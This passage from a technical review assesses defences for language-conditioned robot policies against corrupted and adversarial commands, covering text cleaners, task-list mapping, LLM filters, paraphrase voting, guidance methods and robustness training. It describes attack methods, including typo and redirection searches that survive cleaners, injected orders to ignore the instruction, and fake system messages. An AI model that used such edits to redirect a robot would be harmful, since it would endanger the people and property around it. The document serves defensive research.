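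Testing a defence only against old attacks overstates its strength, because an attacker who knows about the cleaner can choose edits that survive it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues write that they reran the search for each step, with every query passing through the cleaner. That is the right test, but two of their results are hard to reconcile with this account.

With whitespace normalisation in place, 41.8% of the final attack commands still contained spacing that the cleaner removed. With punctuation removal, the cleaner changed 73.6% of them. The search should end by deleting such edits, because they never reach the policy and so don't help the attacker. The order of the two weakest steps is also odd. Attacks succeeded nine points more often against Unicode normalisation than against whitespace normalisation alone. But Unicode normalisation, as the paper defines it, includes whitespace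 normalisation, so any attack that survives it should also survive whitespace normalisation alone. The search may have been incomplete, or may have relied on commands found earlier. A determined attacker could probably beat the figures of 83.7% and 58.3% by using ordinary letter typos, which neither step repairs.

The losses on clean commands are also puzzling, because LIBERO-Goal's instructions contain no punctuation and a command already on the list of known tasks should map to itself. Chance could explain the 1.4% loss, but the 5.8% loss from mapping suggests some clean commands were worded differently from the list.

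### Mapping to a known task

The strongest cleaner compares the typed command with every command on the list and passes on the most similar one:

similarity = ½ × word overlap + ½ × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer text)

"Put the bowl on the staove" shares five of its six words with both "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate". It is 26 characters long, and is one edit away from the first instruction and four from the second. Together, the word overlap and edit distance give scores of about 0.90 and 0.84. The cleaner therefore picks the stove instruction, and the policy receives exactly the wording it was trained on.

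The attack's rules nearly guarantee this success. The original command had to be the closest match to the edited one, so a similar matching program should nearly always recover it. The remaining 7.4% presumably result from differences between the two matching methods. Mapping does not protect against someone who openly types a different command from the list.

The main objection to mapping is that it needs a closed list of tasks. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a mug placed beside a plate. If the list has no task for placing things side by side, the program may pass on a command to set the mug on top of the plate instead. Their version always returns a command, even when the match is poor.

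Even with a complete list, the program can choose the wrong entry. Li and colleagues matched 1,398 reworded LIBERO commands to the training instructions by shared three-letter sequences. The closest match was correct for 95.5% of the commands and, in every suite, for at least 97% of those with typos. It was correct for only 75.7% of Spatial commands with a new sentence structure. Spatial's instructions differ only in where the bowl stands, so a rearranged sentence can resemble the wrong instruction more than the right one. Matching these commands by sentence embeddings was less accurate, at 62.9%.

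Li and colleagues ran no rollouts with this method, but OpenVLA's success rates on Spatial with the right training instruction (85.6%) and with another task's (2.4%) allow a rough estimate. With three-quarters of the restructured commands matched correctly, the expected success is

0.757 × 85.6 + 0.243 × 2.4 ≈ 65%

Without mapping, OpenVLA scored 37.6% on such commands, so even an unreliable match would help it considerably. OpenVLA-OFT would gain nothing. The same calculation for ordinary paraphrases gives about 94%, slightly below the 96% it achieved with the paraphrases themselves. A wrong match is also worse than an awkward sentence, because it gives the robot a familiar command for the wrong task.

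### Filtering and rewriting with a language model

A language model can clean a command without being given a list of tasks. Moskalenko and colleagues gave several models three examples and told them to delete irrelevant text but keep any detail the robot might need. The table gives OpenVLA's success on Goal with their largest filter, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Command | Success without filter, % | Success with filter, % |
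|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| With a long remark | 18.9 | 77.5 |
| With an object location | 25.5 | 77.5 |
| With an infeasible command | 28.0 | 73.0 |
| Paraphrased by a person | 58.2 | 59.2 |

When the filter returned the original command exactly, the success rate is the same as for the clean command. The filter was less reliable when the added text was itself a command. The largest remaining loss was on the Long suite, where UniAct succeeded in 37.5% of rollouts with filtered infeasible commands, compared with 46.5% for clean ones. Smaller filters performed well on random remarks but poorly when the added text resembled a command.

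LLARP's success rate in rollouts with infeasible commands depended on the examples in the filter's prompt. It was 77.6% when all three examples showed random remarks, and 94.9% when they included a location and an infeasible command. The better result therefore depends on knowing in advance what kind of text to expect, and an attacker could choose another kind.

Filtering can also damage a good command. It shortened "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" to "put the moka pot on it", which removed half the task. It barely helped with paraphrases, because they contain no irrelevant text to delete. Moskalenko and colleagues left typos out of their experiments, arguing that preprocessing can handle them. That may be true of most accidental typos, but the redirection attack still succeeded 31.8% of the time after spelling correction.

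Another option is to rewrite the command in words that suit the policy. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to do this from the user's instruction and the first camera image. During training, the model proposed several commands for the same scene, a frozen policy tried each one, and reinforcement learning favoured the commands that led to success. SABER uses the same method to attack the robot.

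The rewriter might describe a champagne glass as "the tall white glass". On VL-Think, a benchmark in which the robot must place an object on the board showing a named symbol, rewriting raised OpenVLA's average success from 24.4% to 63.9% and π0's from 18.3% to 40.0%. The original instructions were correctly written, though, and failed because the policy could not connect words such as "laundry" to the symbols in the picture. The results therefore show how much rewording alone can improve a frozen policy, but not whether a rewriter trained this way would recover a command from a typo or ignore a hostile suffix.

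### Voting over paraphrases

Sampling several answers from a language model and taking the majority often gives better results. Li and colleagues tried the same idea on robots. At every replanning step, they queried the policy with four wordings of the command and carried out the *medoid*, the action with the smallest total distance to the others. They didn't average the actions because averaging two good grasps from opposite sides of an object can cause a collision.

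To see why voting can fail, write the action produced by wording k as

A(k) = a* + b(k) + ε(k)

where a* is a correct action, b(k) is the bias, the systematic error that this wording causes, and ε(k) is random error that averages to zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of K actions is

| (1/K) Σ b(k) |² + (1/K²) Σ E|ε(k)|²

Voting reduces random error because the second term shrinks as K grows, but the first term shrinks only if the biases cancel. Suppose the training instruction causes no bias and three paraphrases push the arm 2, 3 and 3 cm to the left. The average is then 2 cm off, although one of the four queries was right. The medoid is one of the sampled actions, so when most of them are biased, it will usually be biased too.

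The results for the original OpenVLA on Spatial fit this account. Each row comes from 250 rollouts.

| Method | Success, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction alone | 85.6 | |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8 | 16.8 |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2 | 32.4 |
| The paraphrase with the most confident action | 57.6 | 28.0 |
| One paraphrase | 47.6 | 38.0 |
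| Medoid of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0 | 27.6 |

The third row is the realistic case, since a user who rewords a command does not also supply the training instruction. Its 5.6-point advantage over a single paraphrase could be due to chance. Sampling four actions from the same paraphrase raised success by 10.4 points, so some of the error was random. Most of the loss remained because all four samples shared that paraphrase's bias.

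OpenVLA's confidence could not reliably identify the good wording either. When the training instruction was one of four options, the policy was most confident in it at only 37% of replanning steps, compared with 25% for a random choice.

For OpenVLA-OFT, voting made no clear difference on Spatial, but on Goal it scored 4 points lower than using the training instruction alone. Processing four wordings took about three times as long as processing one, even when the program computed the visual features only once.

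All the paraphrases in this experiment came from a correct instruction. If the instruction were corrupted, a program would have to generate the paraphrases from that text. If it misread the destination, every paraphrase could contain the same mistake, and the vote would then be unanimous for the wrong task.

### Strengthening the instruction's influence

A policy that follows the picture and neglects the command has a different problem, and two methods from 2026 address it by comparing the policy's actions with and without the instruction. *Counterfactual Action Guidance*, from *When Vision Overrides Language*, combines them as

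a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary action. Suppose the arm would move 3 cm towards the scene's usual object without a command, and 1 cm towards it with a command for something else. With ω = 2, the result is 3 + 2 × (1 − 3) = −1, so the arm moves 1 cm away from the usual object.

The action without language can come from the same policy with the text left out, or from a separate policy trained only on images. The researchers tested both on LIBERO-CF, a set of new but feasible instructions for familiar scenes.

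| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Completed the requested task, % | Completed the old training task, % |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Guidance from the same policy | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Guidance from a separate image-only policy | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With the separate policy, the robot performed the old task 25 percentage points less often, while success on the requested task rose by less than 9 points. Even with that version of guidance, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 2.1% of the requested tasks.

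These instructions were all correctly written. If corrupted text shifts a_with by an error e, the final action shifts by ω × e, so guidance amplifies the error along with the meaning.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did test damaged text. Its method, *Residual Semantic Steering*, has two parts. The first trains the policy on reworded instructions. The second works while the robot runs, applying the same formula to the policy's scores for possible actions, with a steering coefficient γ in place of ω. The table shows the effect of the second part alone on Goal, where the picture does not reveal the task. A masked word is one replaced with a placeholder.

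| Success on Goal, % | π0 | π0 with steering | π0.5 | π0.5 with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 95.8 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Words in random order | 91.6 | 89.8 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 20% of words masked | 74.8 | 75.4 | 89.6 | 88.2 |
| 40% masked | 33.0 | 44.8 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| 60% masked | 10.0 | 20.4 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| 80% masked | 5.4 | 8.8 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Empty instruction | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 10.8 |

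Steering helped π0 when about half the words were missing but did not clearly help π0.5. It gave little protection against added text. When the instruction contained an irrelevant clause such as "once you've got a steady hold", steering raised success from 55.8% to 59.0% for π0 and from 93.2% to 94.6% for π0.5.

The averages over all four suites look much better. With an empty instruction, steering raised π0 from 25% to 63% and π0.5 from 50% to 71%. But when the instruction is empty, the queries with and without language should be the same, so the formula should add nothing. Zhan and colleagues plot separate training curves for the steered versions, so the improvement probably comes from a difference in training. The improvement is also largest where the scene reveals the task. On Object, the steered π0.5 completed 99.4% of rollouts with no instruction. The model had evidently become better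 at inferring the task from the image, which is the behaviour that steering is meant to suppress.

Stronger steering made damaged text more harmful to π0, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the suites, π0's success rate with 40% of the words masked fell from 61.0% to 25.8% as the steering strength γ rose from 1.25 to 3. Its success rate with the correct instruction also fell, from 92.5% to 82.0%. π0.5 was less sensitive, but its success rate with 80% of the words masked fell from 72.2% to 55.7% over the same range.

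### Refusing a command

All these methods end with the robot doing something. A robot could also stop and ask the user to repeat the command. Chatbot developers sometimes screen text by its *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a language model finds it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity filter would give a random string a high score and easily reject it. A remark about the weather or an English order to ignore the instruction would score low, although such sentences can do as much harm. Typos would score in between, so a threshold strict enough to catch "staove" would probably reject many honest mistakes. Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not include a perplexity filter or an option to refuse in their comparison. Their mapping program could easily let the robot refuse, by asking for confirmation when the best match is poor or two matches score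 almost the same.

The policy's own behaviour gives only a weak warning of failure. Li and colleagues measured how much OpenVLA-OFT's actions differed between wordings of the instruction in Spatial scenes with an extra mug. When a failed rollout was compared with a successful one, disagreement measured from the first query was higher in the failed rollout about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An alarm set to catch 80% of the failures would also have gone off in about two-thirds of the successful rollouts. The failures in this test came mainly from the changed scene, and the measure might work better or worse on corrupted commands.

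In tests by Zhan and colleagues with the instruction "Do something", steering raised the rate at which π0 completed the scene's expected task from 26% to 63%, and π0.5's from 47% to 69%. These results run against their suggestion that steering could make a robot hesitate when a command is too vague to act on. LIBERO counts those rollouts as successes, and it would count a robot that stopped to ask what the user meant as a failure.

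## Defences built in by training

OpenVLA handles other wordings badly largely because fine-tuning gave it only one sentence per task. A developer who can retrain the policy can train it on more wordings of each task or on corrupted instructions. Both approaches recover much of the lost task success on text like that used in retraining. It is less clear how well they would work against an attacker who looks for new edits after retraining.

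### Training on paraphrases

Li and colleagues took the OpenVLA checkpoint for Spatial and trained it for another 2,000 steps on the same demonstrations. They kept the images and actions but replaced the instruction in every training sample with a paraphrase. The 210 paraphrases across the ten tasks changed the words or sentence structure but contained no typos. The training took about an hour and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices.

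Extra training might help regardless of the wording, so as a control, the researchers trained a policy in the same way on the original instructions. The table shows success rates on Spatial, each from 250 rollouts with the same starting positions.

| Policy | Training instruction, % | Paraphrase used in training, % | New paraphrase, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
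| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The original policy scored 38.0 points lower when its instruction was reworded. After paraphrase training, the policy scored 2.0 points higher with a paraphrase than with the training instruction, while the control still scored 32.0 points lower. Repeating both runs with a different random seed gave changes of −2.0 points for the paraphrase-trained policy and −36.8 points for the control.

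The new paraphrases began with polite phrases and filler words, a style absent from training. They were milder than the training paraphrases, but the control still lost 26.4 points on them, while the paraphrase-trained policy lost none. A language model wrote both sets, so the result may not hold for commands that people type.

The method also worked on Goal, where it cut the loss from rewording to 4.0 points, down from 36.8, while the control lost 43.6. OpenVLA-OFT's loss on Goal fell from 10.4 points to zero for paraphrases used in training and from 8.0 to 2.0 for new ones. Its control lost 10.0 and 7.2 points, respectively.

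Ignoring instructions would also make a policy immune to rewording, but the paraphrase-trained OpenVLA did not ignore them. When it received another task's instruction, it completed the original task in only 2.8% of Spatial rollouts and in no Goal rollouts.

The paraphrase-trained policy may still have become too tolerant of small changes in meaning. One of the researchers had judged that some of the Spatial paraphrases described a different task, so a robot that followed them should often have failed the original one. On these paraphrases, the control lost 40.2 points and the paraphrase-trained policy lost 1.9. But training had paired these same sentences with the original actions, and the judgements may have been too strict. Li and colleagues do not settle the question.

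Before the extra training, typos lowered OpenVLA's score by 28.8 points. Afterwards, they lowered it by 6.8 points (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2), even though the training included no typos. The tokenizer splits a misspelled word the same way before and after this training, so most of the original loss must have depended on how the network processed the tokens. However, some of the commands with typos were also reworded, and those commands may account for part of the recovery.

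### Training on corrupted text

STRONG-VLA, a method from Xie and colleagues, trains the policy directly on corrupted text. Its first stage lasts 50,000 steps and uses altered commands and then altered images, with the changes becoming more severe over time. Random strings grow from a quarter of the command's length to its full length, and the share of letters replaced by look-alikes rises from 5% to 30%. Partway through, the method adds fake system messages and orders to ignore the instruction. A second stage of 8,000 steps uses only clean demonstrations, at a tenth of the learning rate.

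The researchers separate the stages because they believe clean and corrupted examples pull the weights in conflicting directions. Their measurements give this limited support. In the original OpenVLA, the gradients for clean and corrupted text had a cosine similarity of 0.09, which means they were almost unrelated, whereas conflicting gradients would have a negative similarity.

The table compares success before and after this training. The first row gives the average over the seven kinds of altered text used in training, and the other rows give results for kinds used only in the test.

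| Text change | OpenVLA, % | OpenVLA-OFT, % | π0, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trained kinds, average | 47 → 68 | 53 → 89 | 55 → 89 |
| "Into" for "in", and similar | 64.5 → 68.3 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 91.5 → 92.3 |
| Object slightly renamed | 55 → 60 | 86.5 → 87.8 | 88 → 88.5 |
| Command repeated | 62.5 → 66.5 | 95 → 96 | 72 → 85.3 |
| Description of irrelevant objects | 17.5 → 32.5 | 2.3 → 63.5 | 3 → 23.3 |
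| Description of the room | 24.8 → 51.8 | 1.8 → 70 | 2.3 → 18 |

On the kinds of perturbation they were trained on, OpenVLA and π0 came close to their clean success rates. The tests used a middle level of severity, so they were no harder than the training. Each injected order in the published examples is a fixed sentence, so the policies may have learned to ignore those particular words. One passage in the paper describes the injected orders as held out for testing, but the training schedule includes them and the averages count them as trained.

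The descriptions are a better test of whether the training carries over to new text. In the examples, they are about 40 words long and come before the command. When tested with these descriptions, OpenVLA-OFT recovered most of its success, but π0 still failed about four times in five. This may be because openpi limits prompts to 48 tokens by default, and a 40-word description would leave too little room for the command.

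Training OpenVLA in two separate stages worked little better than training it on clean and corrupted examples together. When Xie and colleagues combined the examples, the model averaged 65.6% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.7% on new kinds, compared with 68.1% and 55.8% for the two-stage version. With one training seed, differences of about three points could come from chance. Most of the improvement over the original 47% and 45% therefore came from exposure to corrupted text. The comparison has no control with extra clean training alone, but such training had little effect in the paraphrase experiment, which suggests that it would explain little of the improvement here.

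The benefit was uneven on the physical AIRBOT arm. With a random suffix, OpenVLA-OFT never put the carrot in the bowl before training, but it did so in all ten attempts afterwards. On the cube task, its successes with the suffix rose only from one to two, while its successes with clean commands fell from eight to six. Putting an English order before the command gave the same results as the random suffix on both tasks.

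### Choosing which corruption to train on

Training a policy on many kinds of corruption can waste time on those it already handles. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose which kind to train on next. The method covers changes to commands, images and the surroundings, as well as noise in the robot's actions.

For each demonstration, the policy has to predict the recorded action from both the clean input o and an altered version ω(o). With v for π0's predicted direction and u for the correct one, the loss is approximately

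|v(o) − u|² + |v(ω(o)) − u|² + a similar term for disturbed actions

Guo and colleagues' second term compares each prediction with the demonstration rather than with the other prediction. For text, it therefore works much like paraphrase training, although they describe it as requiring consistent actions. Li and colleagues tried an explicit penalty on differences between wordings, and it added no measurable benefit to ordinary paraphrase training.

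The program picks the kind of change with the highest score:

score = recent harm + √( ln n / times chosen )

Harm is the rise in the policy's loss, on a normalised scale, and n is the number of training steps so far. The square root raises the scores of kinds that the program has rarely tried. After 100 steps, a kind with a harm of 0.8 that the program has chosen 50 times scores 1.10. A kind with a harm of 0.3 that it has chosen five times scores 1.26, so the program tries that kind next.

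The LIBERO tests included three kinds of altered command. The table also shows BYOVLA, an earlier method that edits distracting parts of the camera image but not the command.

| Success, % | π0 | π0, RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, BYOVLA | OpenVLA, RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 78.7 | 91.3 | 57.7 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| New sentence structure | 84.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 76.1 |
| Distracting text, typos and similar noise | 79.2 | 80.2 | 49.3 | 62.6 | 64.5 |

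Training helped π0 follow reworded commands but had almost no effect on how it handled noisy ones, which are closest to the attacks studied in this field. The method's main result, a 14-point gain over π0, is an average across 17 kinds of disturbance. Image changes account for about two-thirds of the gain, and language changes for less than a tenth.

OpenVLA gained 15 points on noisy commands, but BYOVLA gained 13 without changing the text or the policy's weights. A cleaner image may make a confusing command less harmful, or results may vary a good deal between runs. Either way, little of the 15-point gain is clearly due to learning to handle noisy text.

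The results for partial versions of the method raise a similar doubt about π0. One version left out the term for disturbed actions but still trained on altered inputs, and another left out the selection algorithm. Both scored slightly below the original π0 on all three kinds of command. Guo and colleagues argue that training against one kind of disturbance can also help with others. That might explain why the full method did better, but not why training on altered inputs alone gave no benefit for language. The paraphrase experiment is stronger evidence because it had a matched control and a second seed.

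Xie and colleagues report that STRONG-VLA beat RobustVLA by 8.1 points on π0 with such noisy prompts. The comparison is doubtful, since the figures they list for RobustVLA match those in the earlier paper to the decimal and probably come from it. Their own prompt puts "I think you can do IT, maybe?" before an intact command. The example in *RobustVLA* has the same opening but also garbles "bowl" into "bBBowl", so STRONG-VLA may have been tested on easier prompts.

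### More informative commands

In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on brief instructions that a vision-language model had expanded with details such as the object's colour, its position and where to grasp it. The full method also alters images from the wrist camera and adds recordings of random and failed movements. The team did not test corrupted text, but their experiments show how a policy responds to longer commands and to a single changed word.

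Eight versions of the policy each attempted 50 pick-and-place cases on a real robot. Detailed test commands lowered the scores of the four versions trained without such commands by 6 to 10 points, and raised the scores of the other four by 2 to 6. Each difference is small for 50 cases, but the pattern held across all eight versions. Even accurate, relevant words can therefore reduce success if the policy was not trained on commands in that style.

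In simulation, the researchers placed the robot in the starting scene for one task and gave it the command for another task with the same object, such as pressing a stapler instead of moving it. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 carried out the new command in 36% of trials and the familiar task in 52%. With the full method, it carried out the new command in 71% of trials, but this fell to 45% when the detailed commands were left out.

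This matters for robustness training, because a policy that learns to ignore small changes in text could also ignore a changed verb. Liu, Sima and colleagues combine both requirements in a measure called GroundFscore:

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

R is how much the action changes when it should stay the same, for example after a paraphrase. S is how much of the required change the policy makes when the task changes. A policy that ignores its text has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores 0. STRONG-VLA and RobustVLA measured only success on the original task, which a policy can also improve by relying more on the picture. Neither had a check like the wrong-instruction test in the paraphrase experiment.

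### Random corruption and an attacker who adapts

The table compares the training text with the test text and gives the success rate on clean commands before and after training.

| Method | Text in training | Text in tests | Clean success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training | New words and sentence structures | The same paraphrases, new polite ones, typos | OpenVLA on Spatial: 85.6 → 81.6 |
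| STRONG-VLA | Random strings, look-alike letters, stray symbols, injected orders | The same kinds, descriptions, repetition, slight rewording | OpenVLA: 70.3 → 69.3; OpenVLA-OFT: 96.5 → 95.8; π0: 89.8 → 92.5 |
| RobustVLA | Altered commands with the same task | Rewording, distracting text, typos | π0: 96.0 → 95.5 |
| Perturbot, detailed commands only | Brief and detailed commands | Brief and detailed commands | π0.5 on a real robot: 42 → 54 |

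Clean success fell only slightly. Paraphrase training lowered it most, by 4.0 points, but the control lost 2.8, so the extra training itself probably caused much of the drop. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 3.2 points after paraphrase training, and its control lost 2.8. Guo and colleagues give no clean success rate for OpenVLA after their training.

No test of the four methods used a program to search for edits that exploit the retrained policy's weak points. The researchers prepared all the test text themselves or with a language model, without looking for those weak points.

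Training on random corruption minimises the average loss over a set of altered commands. An attacker looks for the command with the greatest loss, which can remain harmful even when the average is low. Suppose again that each edit has an independent 2% chance of working, so 128 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. If training reduced the chance per edit to 0.2%, a test with random edits would show a tenfold improvement, but an attacker with 128 attempts would still succeed 23% of the time.

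In the redirection experiments by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, random edits succeeded far less often than the full search. A defence tested only on random edits could therefore look strong while leaving most of the weakness in place.

RobustVLA partly trains against an adaptive attacker. It uses gradients to find the most harmful small changes to image pixels and recorded actions, and trains on those. For text, however, it selects only the kind of change and does not search for the most harmful wording or typo within that kind.

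A proper test would rerun the whole search on the retrained policy, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues report doing for their cleaning steps. Developers could then add the successful edits to the training data and repeat the process. The redirection search can use up to 128 rollouts for one episode, so running it for every training sample would take a lot of computation. Developers could avoid rollouts by choosing edits according to how much they increase the policy's error on recorded demonstrations.
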